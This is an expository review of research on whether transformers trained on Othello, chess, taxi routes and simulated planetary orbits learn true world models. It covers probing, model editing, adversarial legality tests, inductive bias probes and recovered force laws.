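The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memory of similar games does not easily explain this. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by simply adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity.

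The network also has ways to predict moves that don't depend on its representation of the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, which suggests that the network combines several mechanisms.

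Other networks also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that even a one-layer network represents the board, but that only deeper networks use that representation to predict moves. Finding a representation of the board in a network therefore doesn't show that the network's predictions depend on it.

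### Many local rules

A person can follow a game of Othello by using the same rule to update the board after every move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for a game of 60 moves, because each update would need its own layer. It has to work out the current board in a few steps from the whole list of moves.

OthelloGPT seems to track the board partly with many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that other researchers had found earlier. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's internal representation of the board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

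Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain square is empty. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

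They also switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a move to H3 legal. For moves outside the central 16 squares, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth in 34 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move.

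So the network represents the true states of the game, but at least part of its knowledge of the rules is a set of special cases for particular squares. These special cases can be almost always right without including the general rule that a person would write down. But about half of the neurons in the sixth layer did not fit a short rule, and they may take part in more general computations.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

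Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They made three datasets based on real taxi journeys: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and 91 million random walks.

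The networks seemed to have learned the city's street layout. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time. Linear probes could usually identify the current intersection from the last layer.

Vafa and colleagues then used two tests that examine longer continuations. The compression test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. It generates 30 continuations after one route, using only turns to which the network gives a probability above 1 per cent, and checks that each turn also passes this threshold after the other route. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states, and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal from one state but not from the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the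 network identifies, and precision is the share of those it identifies that are in fact legal from only one of the states.

| Result, in per cent | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100 | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |
| Intersections read correctly by a probe | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction, precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
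| Distinction, recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Legal routes with random detours at 10 per cent of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |

The first two networks score low on distinction partly because of how they were trained. A good predictor of shortest routes should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, even if it has a perfect map. The test also brings these networks to each intersection by a random route, unlike anything in their training data.

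Neither explanation applies to the network trained on random walks, but it still failed the compression test half the time. The test is strict, since one turn that falls below the threshold in any of 30 continuations counts as a failure. The same network scored 100 per cent when tested only one turn ahead, so its inconsistencies appear further along the route.

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They used the true intersections and added true streets wherever the directions allowed it. When a network made an illegal turn, they added whichever false street let the route continue longest. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that crossed over others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, and it looked much more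 like Manhattan than the network's map did. So random errors on top of a correct map don't explain the network's mistakes.

The detours tested whether the networks could use what they had learned in a slightly new situation. The harshest detours replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When this happened at 1 per cent of turns, the share of routes that were legal fell from 99 to 66 per cent for the network trained on shortest routes. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so only about a third of routes should have met a detour, and one detour was apparently enough to make most of those routes illegal. The network trained on random walks still produced legal routes 93 per cent of the time with such detours at half of all turns.

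General-purpose language models can be inconsistent in the same way. In the same study, GPT-4 (2023) solved every seating puzzle with three people. But in 79 per cent of cases, it treated two equivalent sets of clues differently, accepting some further clue after one set and rejecting it after the other.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object that the compression and distinction tests depend on an arbitrary threshold. They test only whether a model is sound, meaning that it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that can continue. A sound model may still rule out some legal moves. Soundness is a more modest goal than recovering the whole game, which no learner can be sure of doing from examples alone.

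A single illegal move proves that a model is unsound, so Balogh and Jelasity built attackers to provoke one. The attacker plays White, always legally, and the model plays Black. The strongest attackers choose moves after which the model assigns a high probability to illegal replies. An attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly signals that the game is over.

They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, using six datasets and four training methods. The standard method trained the network to predict the next token, another gave it all the legal moves as its target, and the other two combined these methods with training to report the board. For each network, they started 1,000 attacks from openings in its training data. The table shows the results of an attacker that maximised the total probability of illegal replies.

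| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games, next-token training (per cent) | Successful attacks, next-token training (per cent) | Successful attacks, all legal moves as target (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 million random | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.9 | 99.4 | 96.7 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.8 | 64.4 | 98.5 |
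| 16 million by people online | 99.9 | 48.1 | 95.1 |

None of the 24 networks was sound, and neither were 24 more with a Llama design. A similar attacker, which looked only for the single most likely illegal reply, beat the network trained on 10 million random games 97 per cent of the time. It forced illegal moves in only about 45 per cent of games. Most of its other successes were less damning, because the network had only declared wrongly that the game was over.

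The last column also makes training on all legal moves look worse than it was. With 10 million random games, that same attacker needed an average of 81 moves against a network trained this way, compared with 51 after next-token training. Many of the networks trained on all legal moves did not fail until the game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training, and then failed abruptly. The rules of chess are the same after move 150, so what these networks learned depended on the move number.

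Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the networks use the board that probes can read. Training a network to report the board made its reports almost perfect but hardly improved its resistance to attack. Another attacker, which aimed to confuse the probe, was weak. About 86 per cent of the illegal moves it forced from the network trained on 10 million random games were also illegal on the board the probe read.

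This seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, where changing the network's internal board changed its moves, but the methods differ. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the network's board directly. They read it from the last layer, by which point the network may already have chosen its move, whereas the Othello edits began in earlier layers. Their results are strong evidence that an accurate probe does not prove soundness, but weaker evidence that chess networks don't use a board anywhere in their computation.

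### Random play, expert play and scale

Random games cover many more positions than expert games, and they include legal moves that no good player would make. A network trained only on expert games has little basis for telling an illegal move from a legal but terrible one.

Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 98 per cent on compression and at least 99 per cent on both measures of distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0 on compression and 27 per cent on distinction recall. With random detours at a tenth of moves, the first completed 97 per cent of games legally and the second 5 per cent. However, the first had trained on nearly 180 times as many games. In the taxi study, too, the random-walk dataset was by far the largest, so neither comparison isolates the effect of randomness.

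The chess results are more mixed. With 500,000 games of either kind, the attacker almost always won. With larger datasets and next-token training, the networks trained on skilled play resisted better. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these networks' moves were returning games to familiar positions, so they began some attacks with random legal moves. These attacks showed that expert data had made errors harder to reach but had not removed them. Against the network trained on 16 million online games, the attacker that looked for the most likely illegal reply won about 38 per cent of the time from familiar openings and 86 per cent of the time after 60 random moves.

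As the training data grew from 500,000 random chess games to 2 million and then 10 million, the share of games in which that attacker forced an illegal move fell from 84 to 70 and then 45 per cent. That is a substantial gain in knowledge of the rules, although the share of legal moves in ordinary games rose by less than 4 percentage points over the same range.

There is much less evidence on model size. All the chess networks were the same size. Vafa and colleagues trained networks with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each set of routes, but analysed only the one that predicted new routes better. For random walks this was the larger network, and it still treated equivalent routes differently half the time. To find out whether size alone closes the gap, someone would have to train networks of several sizes on the same games and attack each in the same way.

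## Sequence models of planetary orbits

In the experiments on board games and taxi routes, networks mostly had to continue the kind of sequence they had trained on. Planetary orbits allow a clearer test of whether a network can use what it has learned on a new task. This is because physics has two descriptions of an orbit that give the same predictions, but only one of them helps much with other problems.

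### Ellipses and forces

Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. Anyone who knows the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, and the planet's position at one moment, can calculate its position at any other. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To predict an orbit from this force, one calculates the force, moves the planet a short step and repeats.

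Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units where the star's pull gives it an acceleration of 1 at that distance. In the last 0.2 time units, it moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). By Kepler's method, it moves 0.2 radians around the circle per step, so its next position is (0.980, 0.199). By Newton's method, it would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199) if nothing pulled on it, but the star's pull moves it inward by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, which also gives (0.980, 0.199). Newton's method needs only the last two positions and the law of force, while Kepler's uses the shape of the whole orbit.

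Knowing that a planet's orbit is an ellipse isn't enough to work out the force on the planet, the path of a rocket with its engine running or the motion of three stars of similar mass. Keyon Vafa, who also led the taxi study, explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that Kepler's and Newton's models "worked essentially the same way" for predicting planetary orbits, but Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks.

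### A transformer trained on simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each training sequence listed the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and used each bin as a token. The transformer had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, and the dataset had 20 billion tokens.

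The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stayed still. It can't have done this by storing its training data, because it could hold only about 39 bits per solar system at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, enough for roughly three coordinates.

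### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether the network had learned Newton's description, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned new tasks from a few examples. Every learner needs an inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows, and a network that has learned the true states of a process should favour functions that depend on those states. The "inductive bias probe" tests this in five steps:

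1. Choose the states to test for, such as the positions on a board.
2. Invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on a small set of inputs with these labels.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat this for many random tasks, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves left or right. The table shows four sequences of moves and the predictions that two imaginary learners make after training on each of four tasks. One learner tracks the counter's position, and the other uses only the last move.

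| Moves | Position | Predictions of the learner that tracks position | Predictions of the learner that uses the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Right, right, left | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Right, right, right, left | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

When two sequences end at the same position, the first learner always gives them the same prediction, but the second does so only half the time. When they end at different positions, the first learner's predictions agree half the time, as random labels would. The second learner's agree 75 per cent of the time, because it treats sequences that end with the same move alike. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, since the labels are random and one state's label can't be predicted from another's.

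For orbits, the state consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. The tasks were 100 random weighted sums of these numbers, with 100 labelled examples each. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a simple learner that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

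This test was partly unfair because the network was given only positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do reveal both masses. This network still did poorly, even though they also made the probe easier by labelling two points on every orbit and testing the network on the rest of the same orbits.

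### The force laws that the predictions imply

Vafa and colleagues also trained the original network to predict the force on each planet. They first gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then trained it on 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. Since the masses in a system don't change, the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance.

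To see what law the network's predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions.

| Source of the predictions | Formula found |
|---|---|
| Learner given the true state, all five samples | m₁m₂/r² (correct) |
| Transformer, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
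| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Transformer trained on bodies of similar mass | m₁/e^r |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | m₁ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1/(m₂ − 0.50) |

Three of the five formulas for the original transformer don't include the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained network, so its predictions follow a single function, however complicated. The differing formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits that function, but under either interpretation the network did not use Newton's law.

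### Tests of general language models

The last two rows of the table come from a small test of general language models, whose formulas appear in the July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The prompt described the planet as orbiting the Sun but labeled the forces "outcomes".

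A solver who thinks of the inverse-square law can do this with simple arithmetic. In the example prompt, the planet starts near (−26.06, −7.01), where the squared distance is 728 and the outcome is 0.0000291. At its last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 657, so the outcome should be 0.0000291 × 728/657, or 0.0000322. The models' predictions were mostly poor. The formulas make the failure look worse than it was, though. The forces differed about tenfold between some systems but often by only a few per cent within a single system, so a formula that ignores distance can fit quite well.

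*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and more demanding test that lets language models experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that periodically reverse. A model places test particles, observes how they move, and revises its hypotheses over several rounds. It passes if it predicts the paths of new particles to within about 10 per cent and another language model scores its written explanation at 90 per cent or higher.

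The strongest of the eleven models passed about half the worlds but consistently failed when the physics involved something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are not an upper limit. The test also measures something different from the orbit experiments, because these models have already learned a lot of physics from text and can reason about the results of each experiment.

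### Lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on networks trained on moves along a line and on Othello games. They compared these networks with untrained ones that learned the probe's tasks from scratch. The scores in the table run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

| Network | Treats the same state alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, line with five positions, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
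| Transformer, line with five positions, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), line with five positions, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Every trained network's top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time on the line, and the Othello transformer's was legal 99.9 per cent. The networks did well on the probe when the line had two or three positions and worse as it got longer. The transformer did worse than the recurrent networks.

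In Othello, the transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, the boards they drew were often wrong but still allowed the right legal moves. So the networks seemed to extrapolate from the part of the state that matters for the next token.

But other results from the same study are more favourable. Training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent at identifying which colour had more discs, and from 86 to 97 per cent at identifying whether black had more discs in the top half of the board. The network could therefore use what it had learned about the board on some new tasks.

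One reason for the difference may be that the probe gives every board an unrelated random label. A network that represents the board square by square tends to make similar predictions for boards that differ by only a few discs. This is sensible for counting discs, but it lowers the network's score for telling boards apart.

### How tokens can hide the map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits, beginning with the tokens. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so bins 3,500 and 3,501 are initially as unrelated as bins 1 and 7,000. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

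Liu and colleagues applied linear probes to the token lists in the network that Vafa's team had released. The best weighted sum recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 astronomical units, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. In the recovered coordinates, points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without a good map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

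They studied how such a map forms on a simpler task, predicting a point that moves back and forth along a line as a sine wave. For V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

With 10,000 tokens, the formula gives a map error of 0.008 for 128 bins and 0.13 for 1,024 bins, about 16 times as much. Offsetting this increase takes about 11 times as much data. Representing each token with more numbers helped only up to about eight.

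The formula doesn't extend to the orbit network. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one in ten million, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and found that improvement slows greatly with much more data.

A poor map in the token lists also doesn't prove that the network lacks a good one. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have precise information about position in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be nonlinear. Their finding helps explain why the network had trouble using a few labelled forces to learn a rule about distance, but they did not show that the tokens caused the trouble.

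### Continuous coordinates and short contexts

Vafa and colleagues tried giving the network the coordinates as numbers instead of tokens, but tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When a network generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Tokens limit this buildup by forcing every prediction into one of a fixed set of bins.

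Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to correct errors. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see, using orbits with a single planet and a star of fixed mass. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the properties of the ellipse: the lengths of its two axes, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach and whose length measures how elongated the orbit is.

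| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error when generating orbits | higher | lower |

Between these extremes, longer contexts gave steadily better readings of the ellipse and worse readings of the force. Liu and colleagues call the long-context networks Keplerian and the short-context ones Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted better, probably because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise. Training a long-context network for accurate prediction therefore doesn't favor a switch to using forces.

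The probe results for short contexts partly follow from accurate prediction. For the circling planet, the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one is almost exactly the acceleration times 0.2². Any layer that precisely encodes all three positions therefore also encodes the components of the force, as weighted sums of those positions. The size of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the probe's success with it is better evidence.

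As with Othello, a probe can find something that the network doesn't use. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict simulated physical systems and found that probes could read a system's energy from them, often almost perfectly. But when they replaced the part of a network's activity that represented energy with the value from another state, the network's next prediction barely changed. This was also true for an orbiting body, although the probe was less accurate there (R² of 0.80).

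An orbit's energy determines the length of its ellipse, so the same could be true of the ellipses in Liu and colleagues' networks. However, most of Liao and Cao's networks received the complete current state, which makes energy unnecessary for predicting the next one. The ellipse may be more useful to a network that receives only past positions. Editing the ellipse represented in a long-context network, as Li and colleagues edited the board represented in an Othello network, would show whether the network's predictions depend on it.

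### Did the task require forces?

In the orbit experiments, scaling seems to have failed and a simple assumption seems to have fixed the problem. A summary for general readers on the conference page of *From Kepler to Newton* says that "the key is not providing more data or larger models". Vafa and colleagues cite earlier support for this view. In a 2023 study, Pablo Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, which then recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

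But the evidence about scale is limited. Vafa and colleagues used one size of network for orbits, and Liu and colleagues varied the length of the token lists only on the sine-wave task. The assumption is also stronger than it sounds. Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration and every star in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun, so a network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls.

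Another explanation is that the task never required the network to represent forces. *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), a blog post by Ziming Liu, the reply's first author, argues that several world models can work equally well when a network has only one task. Vafa and colleagues' simulator supports this argument. It left out the planets' pull on each other and calculated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time, so a network that represented ellipses would have captured the procedure that generated its data.

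*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which two different laws fit the data equally well. A body in a circular orbit could be held there by gravity, which weakens with distance, or by a spring-like pull, which strengthens with distance. If the two pulls are equally strong at the orbit's radius, they produce the same motion. A model of any size therefore can't identify the law from data about this orbit alone, however much data it has.

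A different experiment, in which the body starts at rest at twice the radius, can distinguish the two laws. At that distance, the spring-like pull is eight times as strong as gravity, and after 0.4 time units the two predicted distances differ by 0.14. With a measurement error of 0.1, a single test gives the wrong law about 25 per cent of the time, and the average of ten tests does so about 1.5 per cent of the time.

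The orbit datasets are more informative than a single circular orbit because a planet on an elongated ellipse changes its distance from the star, and its changing speed and direction show how the pull varies with distance. So the data contained the inverse-square law for accelerations, but a network could predict the orbits without calculating it. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a different kind of predictive model recovered one of Kepler's laws from simulated orbits. The frequencies it learned scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, compared with −1.5 in Kepler's law. This is weak evidence about what such models tend to learn, since any accurate predictor has to get the length of each planet's year right.

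The second explanation seems to account better for why networks with long contexts learn ellipses. It doesn't fully explain the failure of Vafa and colleagues' network, because nobody has shown that this network represents ellipses either. Liu and colleagues found ellipses only in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates. A network with a usable representation of distance should also have been able to learn an inverse-square rule from thousands of labelled forces, whichever description it used to predict orbits.

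Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting ellipses doesn't work. If researchers trained networks of several sizes on such data, with long contexts and continuous coordinates, they could find out whether scaling leads networks to learn forces when prediction depends on them. They would also have to give the networks new tasks after training, since Liu and colleagues tested for forces only with probes.
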